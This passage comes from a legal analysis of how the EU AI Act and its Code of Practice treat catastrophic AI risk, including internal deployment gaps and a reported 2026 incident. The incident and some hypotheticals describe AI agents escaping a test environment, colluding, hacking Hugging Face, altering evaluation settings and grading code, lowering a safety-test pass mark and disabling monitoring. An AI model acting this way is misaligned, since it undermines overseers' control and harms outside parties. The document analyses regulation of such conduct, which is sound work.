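Elcano thinks lawmakers left some of these gaps on purpose. Making bioweapons, defrauding people and attacking computer networks were already crimes, and other EU laws cover matters such as the cybersecurity of products. But Elcano is assessing whether other countries should copy the Act, and a country that did so would not get those other laws with it. The test is fair for that purpose, but it understates how well EU law as a whole protects people in Europe.

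Elcano criticised the Act for not covering intimate images made without consent or AI-generated child sexual abuse material, but the 2026 amendments ban both.

Elcano found that the Act addresses biological and chemical weapons only through generic duties of risk management and incident reporting for models with systemic risk. This accurately describes the Act's articles, none of which requires a developer to check whether its model can help someone grow a pathogen. But Elcano did not consider Recital 110, which names these weapons, or the Code, which lists them first among the four risks.

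The difference between a binding statute and a voluntary code explains only part of the disagreement. A company that has not signed the Code, such as Meta, still has the Article 55 duties for any model with systemic risk that it supplies in the EU, and Recital 110 makes it hard to argue that biological weapons are not among those risks. The company avoids only the Code's specific commitments on how to carry out those duties. So the statute is enough to make biological weapons count as a systemic risk, but a provider's duty to investigate that risk thoroughly is much clearer under the Code. "Almost unregulated" is therefore too harsh a description of frontier developers, though it is closer to the truth for models outside the systemic-risk category.

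Elcano's criticism is stronger for rogue AI, meaning an autonomous system that someone deliberately launches with a destructive goal. Its example is ChaosGPT, an agent whose user told it in 2023 to destroy humanity. The Act's human-oversight rules for high-risk systems probably would not help, although Elcano suggests they might a little. A person who launches such an agent is unlikely to follow the rules, and they do not apply until December 2027.

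The Code does not fully close this gap. If the agent attacks hospital networks, the provider of the underlying model should have considered this under cyber offence. But the definition of loss of control does not specify which people must be able to stop the agent, and an agent that does exactly what its malicious owner wants is still under that owner's control. Samwald and colleagues tell signatories to interpret the Code in light of its aim of reducing systemic risk, so a provider acting in good faith would include this case under loss of control. A provider that wanted to avoid the obligation could still argue that the definition does not cover it.

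Elcano also worries that developers will dismiss harmful uses as unforeseeable, noting that OpenAI argued in court that it was not responsible for a user's self-harm because the user had misused ChatGPT. This worry matters less for systemic risk than Elcano assumes, because Article 3(65) requires only that the harmful effects be actual or reasonably foreseeable, whatever the model's purpose. A developer cannot easily call an effect unforeseeable when the Act's recitals describe it.

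### Four cases

A chatbot that coaches a small group through making a pathogen is the clearest case of systemic risk. It threatens public health, Recital 110 covers it, and the Code requires providers to assess it. The Code also covers accidents, such as a legitimate laboratory following a model's bad advice and letting a virus escape. A chatbot that only repeats textbook information would probably not count, because it does not make a weapon much easier to obtain.

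The members of the group have no duties under the Act, because it exempts individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes (consolidated text reproduced in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*). Elcano considers this exemption an especially serious gap. It matters little for catastrophic harm, since a duty in the AI Act will not deter people who are willing to kill thousands. The Act has to address that harm through duties on the model's provider, and criminal law can deal with the group.

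Suppose an agent built on a model already on the EU market copies the model's weights to rented servers in three countries. For six weeks the copies only earn money to pay for the servers, and the damage comes to a few thousand euros. The danger still counts as a systemic risk, because risk under the Act includes harm that has not happened yet, so the provider has to consider what the copies might do next. The value-chain condition is again hard to apply, because no company supplies the copies and they are no longer in the value chain. Recital 110 also supports treating the danger as a systemic risk, since it mentions models that make copies of themselves.

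The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, however dangerous they are. This exclusion covers private contractors as well as armed forces. For defence, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* bases the exclusion on the EU treaties and on the role of public international law in governing defence policy.

According to an article on the legal site Verfassungsblog, the wording dates from the final stage of the trilogues, and national security will probably be hard to separate from public security. The Act probably does not apply when an intelligence service uses face-matching software to look for a terrorist, but it may well apply when the police use the same software for the same search.

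The AI Act's exclusion for military and national security purposes mentions only "AI systems", whereas its exemptions for scientific research and for testing before release mention "AI systems or AI models". This suggests that lawmakers named models when they wanted to exclude them. A company that sells one model to both the public and a defence ministry therefore seems to keep its Article 55 duties for the model, even though the ministry's targeting system is outside the Act. The company would still have to consider whether a foreign army could use its public chatbot to develop a nerve agent. It is less clear whether these duties apply to a model built for a single ministry, because EU supervision of that model could interfere with a member state's powers over its own security.

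Some catastrophes therefore fall entirely outside the Act. If a ministry's own AI system misread radar data and recommended a nuclear strike, the AI Office would have no authority over how the ministry had tested or used it. Clara Torregrosa Basco, a researcher who contributes to the military-cooperation body Finabel, found that no binding international legislation on AI in warfare fills this gap. The general laws of war still apply, but they were not written to govern AI testing.

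Slow concentration of power fits the definition least well. For example, over eight years one developer's agents might take over the bookkeeping, hiring and contracts of a third of Europe's companies, and several governments might come to depend on them. The Code gives concentration of power as an example for signatories to consider, and the definition includes harm to "society as a whole". Elcano overlooks this when it describes corporate concentration of power as "entirely unattended" by the Act.

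In practice, though, Elcano is nearly right about the risk from the developer's dominance. The developer could deny that the danger is specific to high-impact capabilities, because its dominance may owe as much to its money, data and chips as to what its models can do. It also assesses risk model by model, and each release might add too little to count. And it would have to report its own commercial success to the AI Office as a danger.

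### How open should the definition be?

Carey argues that the systemic-risk category "institutionalises" uncertainty, making it a lasting part of the law. Lawmakers did not know what harm general-purpose models would do, so they wrote a category for others to fill in later rather than deciding which dangers to prevent. They tied it to thresholds based on past models. Regulators and courts now have to find experts who can tell them what systemic risk is, but the field has few settled answers.

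Carey uses a fishing rule to illustrate the problem. The EU regulated the mesh of fishing nets to let small fish escape, which scientists believed would prevent overfishing. Some later questioned the policy because removing the largest fish weakened the genetic stock. The rule was clear enough for scientists to show what was wrong with it. Systemic risk is much vaguer. Borrowing a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, Carey compares the Act's thresholds to empty formulas that give the impression of action but leave the decisions open.

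Carey also objects that developers, who have the most expertise, will largely define systemic risk and may reduce it to whatever they can measure. Carey saw signs of this in the Code's third draft, which moved risks to fundamental rights to a list of optional considerations.

Much of this criticism does not apply to the main catastrophic dangers. Recital 110 names them and the finished Code defines them, so a developer knows that it must examine biological weapons and loss of control, even though nobody has told it how much risk is acceptable. The criticism is much stronger for concentration of power and other dangers outside the Code's four, because two honest developers could search for those and produce entirely different lists.

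Carey finds the category of systemic risk too open, while Khutsishvili objects that the Act treats systemic risk as a settled concept and fixes its categories too early. She adds that the Act does not engage with alignment or control, but this is hard to reconcile with Recital 110, which mentions both. The two critics are looking at different parts of the definition. It strictly ties the source of danger to the capabilities of advanced models but is flexible about what the harm might be.

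The flexibility is useful because some dangers will be new. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives this reason for regulating the most advanced models, which may pose "novel risks" because they push the state of the art. A list fixed in 2021 would probably have included biased software for courts and employers, but is unlikely to have included AI agents that reuse accounts left behind by earlier agents, as happened in the British tests. Lawmakers would have needed years to add a danger like that by amendment.

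But it would be hard to penalise a company for overlooking a danger that nobody had named, so the open part of the definition works better as a duty to keep looking for new dangers than as a basis for fines. The Code can make new dangers more definite over time, because signatories must take into account any relevant information that the AI Office or the Scientific Panel sends them or publishes. If the panel warned about a new way for agents to evade monitoring, signatories would have to consider it the next time they identified risks. Developers that haven't signed the Code have made no such commitment.

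## Does the law apply before a model is released?

The AI Act requires developers to assess systemic risks only in models it covers, and it normally covers a model once the provider places it on the EU market. But companies use their most capable models themselves first. Researchers call this internal deployment, whether or not the company ever releases the model. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 six months before the public did.

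*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes how the models companies use internally differ from the ones customers get. Companies often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and give these versions far more access. An agent inside the company may be able to read its private code, rewrite experiments, start training runs and direct other AI systems, none of which a customer's chatbot can do on the developer's computers.

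For loss of control, the most important internal use is AI research. In 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, set a goal of an automated research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Suppose an agent like that maintains the safety tests for the company's next model, and one test keeps failing. The agent lowers the pass mark from 95% to 80% to finish its task, and the engineers release the model based on the result. A fault in an agent that was never released has then affected a product that millions of people use.

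Applying the law only from release makes more sense for the risk that people use a model to build weapons. Before release, only employees and a few outside testers can ask the model about pathogens, whereas afterwards any customer can try. A dishonest employee or a thief who copied the weights could still misuse an unreleased model, but few people have that opportunity.

### What the text exempts

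Under Article 2(1)(a), the Act covers providers that place an AI system on the market or put one into service, which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". For general-purpose models, the article mentions only placing on the market. Machinery law goes further, treating a firm that builds a press for its own factory as a manufacturer.

Three other provisions seem to protect unreleased models:

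- Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on AI systems and models before anyone places them on the market or puts them into service.
- Article 2(6) exempts systems and models that companies develop and use "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development".
- Article 3(63), the definition of a general-purpose model, leaves out models that companies use for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market.

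Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal analysis on a Chinese news site, argues that the duties to evaluate a model, secure it and report incidents all depend on the model being released. It bases this on the definitions of a model and of a provider, which is someone who places a model on the market, but accepts that the text leaves room for interpretation. If this narrow reading is right, a company could use the world's most capable model on its own servers for years without any duty under Article 55.

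### Four arguments for covering internal use

Pistillo of Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, examines four arguments for the opposite view. All of them rely on Article 2(1).

The most direct argument that the Act applies before release is that a company puts an AI system into service when it gives the system to its own staff. The Act's definitions do not require outside users, and the company can be foreign. But the use has to be "in the Union", and it is unclear what that means for software. The argument looks strong if an American company's engineers in Paris use a research agent that runs on servers in Texas, but it mostly fails if only the engineers in San Francisco use it.

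Pistillo also considers whether internal use could count as placing a system on the market. The Act's definition covers supply for use "in the course of a commercial activity", even free of charge. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product law, describes commercial activity as providing goods in a business-related context. The EU's 2023 deforestation regulation includes goods a trader uses in its own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give a model "used for internal processes" as an example of placing on the market. Even so, Pistillo doubts this argument because it stretches the ordinary meaning of the words and leaves almost no difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

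The Act also applies to deployers in the EU, so a developer with European staff could be a deployer of its own system, even if it built the system elsewhere. This would do little to prevent a catastrophe, because Article 55 binds providers of models, while the duties of deployers mostly concern high-risk uses such as hiring.

The last argument relies on the Act's coverage of providers and deployers outside the EU when their system's output is used inside it. In Pistillo's example, a foreign company runs a research agent entirely abroad and shares the results with its staff in the EU, who use them. On this argument, the Act could apply to agents that no employee in the EU uses directly, but a company could avoid this by keeping the results out of its EU offices.

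### From systems to models

These arguments mainly concern AI systems, whereas Article 55 applies to models. Pistillo connects the two through Recital 97, which says a model "should be considered to be placed on the market" when its provider builds it into a system of its own and puts that system into service. An agent needs tools, permissions and access to the company's computers before it can do research, so most useful internal deployments involve such a system.

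Pistillo adds that, under the narrow reading, the Act would perversely cover an internal system built on a weak, specialised model but not one built on the company's most capable general-purpose model.

The connection is weaker than Pistillo suggests. Recital 97 also states that the duties should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. Pistillo mentions this only in a footnote, but it would probably be a company's main defence.

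The Commission could reply that an agent that writes the code for the next commercial model is essential to a product. This argument is persuasive for a company like Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reported that AI wrote about 90% of its internal code. It is less persuasive for an agent that explores ideas that may never reach a product.

Another difficulty is that recitals are not binding. Pistillo rejects a broad reading of the research exemption by citing rulings of the EU's Court of Justice that a recital cannot override an article. A company could use the same rulings to argue that Recital 97 cannot override the definition in Article 3(63). The Commission could reasonably answer that Article 3(63) excludes a model only until its provider places it on the market, and that the recital helps explain when that happens.

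### When is AI research "scientific"?

Even if the Act covers internal deployment, Article 2(6) could exempt much of it because developers use their best models for research. Pistillo argues that the exemption is narrow because it applies only if the company both developed the model and uses it solely for scientific research, which Recital 25 distinguishes from "product-oriented" research.

The Act defines neither kind of research, so Pistillo borrows definitions from REACH, the EU's 2006 regulation on chemicals. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments under controlled conditions using less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means developing a product or scaling up its production, for example in a pilot plant. The distinction therefore depends on the work's scale and purpose.

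Scientific research on AI would include training a small model to deceive people so that researchers can study deception safely. It would also include training models so that researchers can learn how neural networks carry out their calculations. An agent that finds ways to use a company's chips more efficiently would fall outside the exemption, because its work helps the company build better products.

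It is hard to tell from a project's scale or purpose whether the research exemption covers it. The Large Hadron Collider is enormous and purely scientific, and Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) accepts that the Commission might extend the exemption to AI research on that scale. Scientific research also has a much broader meaning in EU data-protection law, where it includes applied and company-funded research. An agent's purpose can also be uncertain. It might study a new learning method out of scientific interest, and the company might use that method two years later to train a commercial model.

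Still, a company that sells AI would struggle to show that it has no commercial purpose in making its AI more capable. The narrow reading of Article 2(6) therefore seems right for most research that could lead to loss of control.

The exemption in Article 2(8) leaves a larger gap. Pistillo reads it as covering the period before any deployment, inside or outside the company, so it ends when staff start using a system for real work. Testing before that point is exempt, and so is at least some training, though it is unclear which stages. Developers give agents tools and difficult goals during both training and testing, so an agent could escape before anyone has put it into service.

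In a memorandum, Pistillo concludes that internal or external deployment brings a system under the Act unless the exemption for scientific research applies, but still calls the matter an "open question". Kwon and Casper largely adopt this reading and add that important boundaries remain untested.

### Duties that reach back before release

Pistillo warns against confusing two questions: whether the Act covers a model that never leaves its developer, and whether developers have duties before they release a model that the Act does cover. It is much clearer that they have duties before release in the second case. Article 55 includes risks from a model's development. The Code requires signatories to assess and mitigate systemic risk along the "entire model lifecycle", and to continue developing or using a model only if they judge the risk acceptable. Companies must also notify the Commission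 when a model will pass the computation threshold, which implies that the law can apply to them while they are still training the model.

But on the narrow reading, these early duties depend on an eventual release. Suppose two companies each train a model in January and start using it for their own research in March. In June, both discover that their models sometimes disable monitoring software. One company reduces the problem and releases its model in September, so it has to explain in its Model Report why the risks are acceptable and how it has used the model internally. The other decides that its model is too dangerous to release and keeps using it for research. It does not have to send the AI Office a report on that model, even though its model is more worrying.

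The Code cannot correct this, because it applies only to models that the Act covers. The law would then reward a company for keeping a dangerous model to itself. Keeping the model internal might be the right choice for preventing weapons misuse, since fewer people could use it, but it would not help prevent the model from escaping.

Even the company that releases its model could use it for six months before the AI Office receives the report. The office might know from the notification that the model exists, but not that it disables monitoring software.

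### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper compared the AI Act and its Code with a US federal bill and with state laws in California and New York, which expressly mention internal use. They found three gaps that could let internal systems escape oversight.

One gap is unclear scope, which in the EU includes the dispute over Articles 2(6) and 2(8). Kwon and Casper add that even if a model is clearly covered, a company that sets its own risk tiers might decide that an internal system needs fewer safeguards because its users are employees. This reasoning makes some sense for weapons misuse, but an internal system with access to training runs could easily pose a greater risk of loss of control than a released one.

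Another gap arises because assessments happen at particular moments, while the system keeps changing. A public product has distinct versions, partly because customers dislike surprises, but engineers can retrain an internal agent every week, connect it to new tools and make several variants of it. If the agent's success rate on a dangerous task rises by 1% each week relative to the week before, each change may seem unimportant, even though the rate will be almost 50% higher after 40 weeks.

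The Code deals with this better than a yearly review would, because a signatory must update its Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its safety case has been "materially undermined". But the signatory judges what is material, and Kwon and Casper worry that many small changes could add up without triggering a new assessment.

The remaining gap is in what regulators know about unreleased models. Customers, journalists and rivals study a released model, but outsiders may not even know that an internal one exists. The AI Office can demand documents, but it needs some idea of what to ask for. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power in the United States, where government inspectors work at the plants, and with medicine, where companies submit trial plans before they test a drug.

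According to Kwon and Casper, while a model stays inside a company, the AI Office mainly receives the Safety and Security Framework and reports of serious incidents. The much more detailed Model Report is due only when the company places the model on the market.

This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the Model Report should be due at that point too. The dispute over the recital therefore affects both the scope of the Act and the information gap, because its outcome may determine whether the AI Office sees test results for models that the public never uses.

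### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of the test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that they exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet. They then broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform.

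METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Stan's July article described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the evaluation, but METR found that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the scoring worked, rather than stealing the answers.

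Huxiu reports that OpenAI's staff saw unusual communication during tests in May but let training continue. If so, the best time for a regulator to step in was during training and testing, the stages that Article 2(8) most clearly exempts.

The legal position depends partly on which models took part. Stan writes that two OpenAI models were involved, including its "flagship Sol", which suggests that Sol was already on sale. According to OpenAI's own report, quoted in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026), an "internal-only research model" had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident". So an unreleased model appears to have played a larger role than Sol.

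Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, cites a September New York Times report that it was unclear whether the Act could be enforced over the break-in, because the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. The break-in also happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, as Soares (2026) notes in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

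The table applies the main readings to the two models, assuming that Sol was on the EU market in July.

| Reading of the law | Sol | The research model |
|---|---|---|
| Only release brings a model under the Act | Covered | Not covered |
| Internal deployment also counts | Covered | Covered only if OpenAI had already put it to work with a link to the EU, and not solely for science |
| Release brings duties for the whole lifecycle | Covered | Covered if OpenAI later releases it in the EU |
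| Versions from one large training run are a single model | Covered | Covered if it shares a training run with a model on the EU market |

The Commission has its strongest case with Sol. Article 2(8) exempts tests only before a model reaches the market, and Article 55 covers risks from development as well as from customers' use. The Commission's guidelines treat versions from the same large training run as one model, so OpenAI would have a weak defence if it argued that it was testing an unreleased version with reduced safeguards.

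It is much harder to apply the law to the research model. Even if Pistillo is right about internal deployment, Article 2(8) exempts tests of a model that nobody has yet put to use. The description "internal-only research model" suggests that OpenAI used it for research, but doesn't show where, or whether the research was meant to improve products. The reading most favourable to regulators could therefore exclude the model with the largest known role in the attack.

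The Commission could also point out that the agents left the test and reached Hugging Face's real servers. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions. However, *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes such testing as a temporary trial outside the laboratory, with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. OpenAI had not planned such a trial, so the phrase is hard to apply to an accidental escape.

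A better argument is that breaking into another company is not research, testing or development. But this would cover only what the agents did after they got out, not the poor containment that let them escape, which is what a regulator trying to prevent a catastrophe most needs to examine.

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that OpenAI notified the EU authorities of the break-in, but that EU rules do not require an independent investigation. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the break-in was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. If only the research model had taken part, for example, the case for a duty to report would have been much weaker.

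An incident with no outside victim would also be easier to miss. According to an OpenAI account that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers on 19 July, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code. No other company could have noticed and reported this. Yet agents that interfere with their developer's own tests are a more direct warning of loss of control than agents that attack an outside party.

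### Where the Commission stands

Under the Commission's guidelines, some internal use of a model counts as placing it on the market. This is the closest there is to an official position on internal use, but the guidelines are not binding and do not make clear how Article 2(8) applies to tests.

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations. Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, writes that lawyers think the research exemption means the Act does not apply to testing. The Commission seems to disagree at least in part, since it has asked developers whether their models run in environments the models cannot break out of. But asking a question does not establish a legal duty, and a fined company could ask the EU courts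 to interpret Article 2(8).

According to Uuk's summary of the New York Times report, the Commission's leaders had not decided by late September whether to tighten regulation. Some members of the European Parliament had proposed adding liability rules to the Act. Such rules might help a company like Hugging Face claim compensation, but they would not by themselves let the AI Office supervise a model before its release.

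Lawmakers could settle part of the dispute by making "putting into service" a trigger for general-purpose models, as it already is for AI systems. This would clearly cover a research agent that a company's staff use in Paris, but it would not cover one used only in San Francisco or the tests that come before any use. To cover those tests, lawmakers would also have to narrow Article 2(8), for instance by ending the exemption for tests in which a highly capable agent could reach outside networks. To cover models used only outside the EU, they could attach the duties to the company instead of the individual model, so that any developer selling a frontier model in the EU would also have to manage the risks of the models it keeps for itself.

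## Does a fundamental-rights framing help or hinder work on catastrophic risk?

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights lists the rights that EU law protects most strongly, including life, privacy, data protection, free expression and equal treatment. It has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since 2009, and it binds the EU's institutions, as well as the member states when they apply EU law. A law may limit most of these rights, but only as far as necessary and without destroying their essence.

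The AI Act's first article sets the aim of protecting health, safety and fundamental rights, and the Code of Practice repeats it. The objectives in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), an unofficial online copy that one of the drafters maintains, also mention democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection. Concern for rights explains most of the Act's bans, such as the one on social scoring, and most of its listed high-risk uses, such as hiring. None of the bans concerns weapons or loss of control.

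The most direct duty is the fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27. Some deployers of high-risk systems must carry it out, mainly public bodies, companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. For example, before a city council uses software to rank applicants for social housing, it must work out whom the ranking could harm, how staff will supervise it and what to do if something goes wrong. According to Uuk, the duty applies from 2 December 2027, and the Commission is taking comments on a draft template until 15 January. Gill-Pedro (2025), in *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act*, argues that national authorities may demand more than Article 27 does, but that providers' duties are the same across the EU so that AI can circulate freely.

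A frontier developer such as OpenAI would have to carry out the assessment only if it used a high-risk system in one of these ways itself. Article 27 also exempts AI that helps run critical infrastructure, the listed use closest to a physical catastrophe.

### Too little of both?

In *The EU AI Act*, Almada and Petit (2025) describe the Act as a hybrid of product safety and rights protection, and warn that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two. In an earlier version of the article, they more bluntly called the Act a "medley" that risks delivering too little of both. Their argument draws on three themes from research on law and technology: technology changes faster than law, how regulators view a technology affects how they deal with it, and institutions tend to keep the approach they started with.

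Product-safety law and rights law can judge the same system differently. Suppose hiring software wrongly rejects only 2% of good applicants, but nearly all the people it wrongly rejects are disabled. A product-safety assessor might accept the low error rate, while a court would probably find unlawful discrimination. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks until what remains is acceptable, which Oxford Law Blogs (2025) calls "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". Kaminski and Selbst point out that the Act gives individuals no right of redress, and that its institutions monitor products on the market rather than hear rights cases. The handbook chapter *The European Union's AI Act* also warns that the Act may protect rights far less than it promises, because it leaves critical tasks to providers.

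A fundamental-rights framing can also hinder work on safety. The standards bodies were reluctant to set thresholds for harm to rights, which probably contributed to the delay of the whole high-risk tier, including its rules on physical safety.

The argument is weaker for frontier models because their rules did not have to wait for those standards. But the chapter on general-purpose models also combines rights and safety, since the definition of systemic risk covers harm to both fundamental rights and public health.

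### Improbable disasters and identifiable people

Rights law works best when a particular person has a claim. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that would have let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner. The court refused to weigh the lives of innocent passengers against those of people on the ground, even if the people on the ground outnumbered them. Preventing catastrophe, by contrast, depends on adding up small chances across large populations. A rejected job applicant can sue, but the people a future engineered pathogen might kill cannot go to court today, and each of them has only a tiny chance of being a victim.

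Rights can also restrict safeguards. One way to catch would-be bioterrorists is to scan every chatbot conversation and store the records for years. In 2014 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a directive that made telecoms companies keep data on everyone's communications, because it interfered with privacy more than was strictly necessary. A law that required AI developers to store every chat would face a similar test. A narrower law, such as a duty to keep conversations that a filter has flagged as possible weapons work, would be more likely to pass.

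Critics of the rights framing also worry that officials who work on face recognition will have less time for loss of control. The AI Office did have to develop the template for the rights impact assessment. But there is little evidence that work on rights has displaced work on catastrophic risk. Uuk reports that in November 2026 the Act's Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the digital-rights group CDT Europe as one of its two co-chairs. At the same meeting, the AI Office briefed members on safety incidents and the automation of AI research, and the members discussed AI agents as a possible topic for their own work.

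### What rights can add

The Charter protects the right to life, and EU law already links that kind of protection to product safety. The General Product Safety Regulation describes consumer safety as a principle that the Charter enshrines.

The right to life can also protect people nobody could have identified in advance. In 1993, two years after experts had warned the authorities, methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and buried nearby homes, killing 39 people. In 2004 the European Court of Human Rights held that Turkey had violated the right to life by failing to act. That court is not part of the EU, but its rulings guide the interpretation of the Charter. Turkey had a duty to protect the residents even though nobody knew which of them would die, and this largely answers the objection that rights law needs an identifiable victim. But the ruling came eleven years after the explosion,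 it concerned a state and not a company, and the experts had warned of a specific danger at a specific place. A court would probably hesitate to find such a clear duty where experts disagree by a factor of a hundred about the odds.

A rights framing also broadens what counts as severe harm, which helps it cover loss of control over AI. Suppose AI agents gradually take over a government's payments and records until ministers can no longer change how the agents work. Voters would have lost much of their power over the state, even if nobody had died and the financial loss was small. A regulator who counted only deaths and financial losses would treat this as a minor harm.

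Under the Code, a developer's managers decide how much risk of an epidemic is acceptable, though most of the people who would bear that risk have never dealt with the company. It is hard to take those people's rights seriously and still think the managers should decide alone.

A fundamental-rights framing also helps campaigners on catastrophic risk find allies. In March 2025 The Future Society and Pour Demain, which both campaign for stricter rules on frontier AI, signed CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) along with free-speech, privacy and children's groups. The two sides want many of the same things, such as independent assessment and published safety reports. But the alliance has limits. Only one other organisation, the French AI safety centre CeSIA, joined The Future Society and Pour Demain on the November 2026 letter about checking developers' declarations.

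### How much remaining risk is acceptable?

The 2021 proposal required providers of high-risk systems to reduce risk "as far as possible". In *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) called this unworkable if read narrowly, since a provider can nearly always do a little more. They favoured a test of reasonableness. The final Act requires providers to reduce risks as far as is "technically feasible" and to ensure that the remaining risk is acceptable.

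Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* (2026) interprets these rules through the safety-engineering principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". Some risks are never tolerable, and Teichmann places the practices the Act bans in this category. Others are too small to require action. For risks in between, a company must keep reducing the risk until the next step would cost grossly more than it is worth. Teichmann concedes that the Act has no figures for harms such as bias or lost privacy, so someone must make a political and ethical judgement.

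This principle and a rights-based limit can give different answers. Suppose a model, with all its cheap safeguards in place, adds a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of an epidemic that would kill a million of the EU's 450 million people, an average of 500 deaths a year. Ending public access to the model's biology functions would cut the chance to 1 in 2,500 and the average to 400, but would cost €20 billion a year in lost benefits, or €200 million for each death avoided. If regulators normally spend up to €3 million to prevent a death, that cost is grossly disproportionate, and the principle allows the company to leave the functions in.

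A rights-based answer depends on whether people's claims are assessed before or after the event. Before it, each person's yearly risk is about 1 in 900,000, roughly a fortieth of the average risk of dying on the EU's roads, which is a weak basis for a complaint. After it, a million people would be dead, and arguing that safety would have cost too much is no defence if they had a right to it. Rights law has no settled way to choose between these views, so it could be laxer than the engineering principle or far stricter.

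Engineers have a better tool for this case, a separate limit on the chance of a disaster. In 2001 Britain's Health and Safety Executive suggested that an industrial accident killing 50 or more people is intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. The model in the example exceeds that limit with or without its biology functions, whatever the benefits. The example's figures are invented, and nobody can yet measure such odds. Even so, this kind of limit suits catastrophic risk better than anything in rights law. Rights do provide a reason to have a limit that benefits cannot outweigh, and to let a public authority set it.

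### The fight over the Code's list

The first draft of the Code, published in November 2024, listed six systemic risks. By the third draft, in March 2025, only four risks were compulsory, the same four as in the final text, and discrimination had moved to an optional list. In *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*, Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025) found privacy, free expression and child sexual abuse material on that list too. The optional list also included major accidents, critical infrastructure and the stability of the financial system, so the change did not simply put physical safety ahead of rights.

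Under Oliver, Peukert and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), providers would commit to "selecting" the risks that deserved further work. They would select an optional risk only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities, and they would have to set risk tiers only for the four compulsory risks.

The objections came within weeks. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) appeared on 18 March. The joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, followed. It cited another letter of objection from people who had negotiated the Act for Parliament and the Spanish presidency. Caroli had helped to write the Act as a parliamentary adviser.

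The drafters' main defence was the wording of the Act, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models. They also wrote, in a passage that CDT quotes, that the optional risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". According to the joint letter, they also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that companies already used. In their July statement, on the Future of Life Institute's page, the drafters held to their view of the definition and asked the Commission to declare that the duties cover only risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities".

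CDT replied that a risk can be systemic because of a model's reach, and that Recital 110 mentions bias and discrimination. It also doubted that other laws would fill the gap. Suppose a company builds a hiring tool on a model that marks down applicants who write in African American English. The Act requires the company to address only risks it can reduce through the tool's design or by informing users, and the company cannot retrain someone else's model. CDT cited research in which larger models understood this dialect better but were also more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds for today's models, some discrimination grows with capability and might meet the drafters' test.

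The drafters have the stronger argument about the word "specific", and a short list probably concentrates effort on the worst dangers. But their reading could help developers disregard even weapons misuse once cheap models can also assist with it. CDT's reading, under which reach and scale also count, would make that much harder to justify. People worried about catastrophe therefore have their own reason to support CDT's reading.

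The final Code is a compromise. Providers now commit to "identifying" systemic risks instead of selecting them. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), they draw up their list from types of risk that include fundamental rights. A provider therefore has to consider discrimination, but must analyse it in depth only if it concludes that the risk is systemic, whereas it must always analyse the risk from biological weapons. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, said that the final draft included important provisions on rights and also gave providers important concessions (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*). WITNESS, a human-rights group, called the Code a significant step in *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* but complained about closed-door meetings with industry.

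### ChatGPT under two laws

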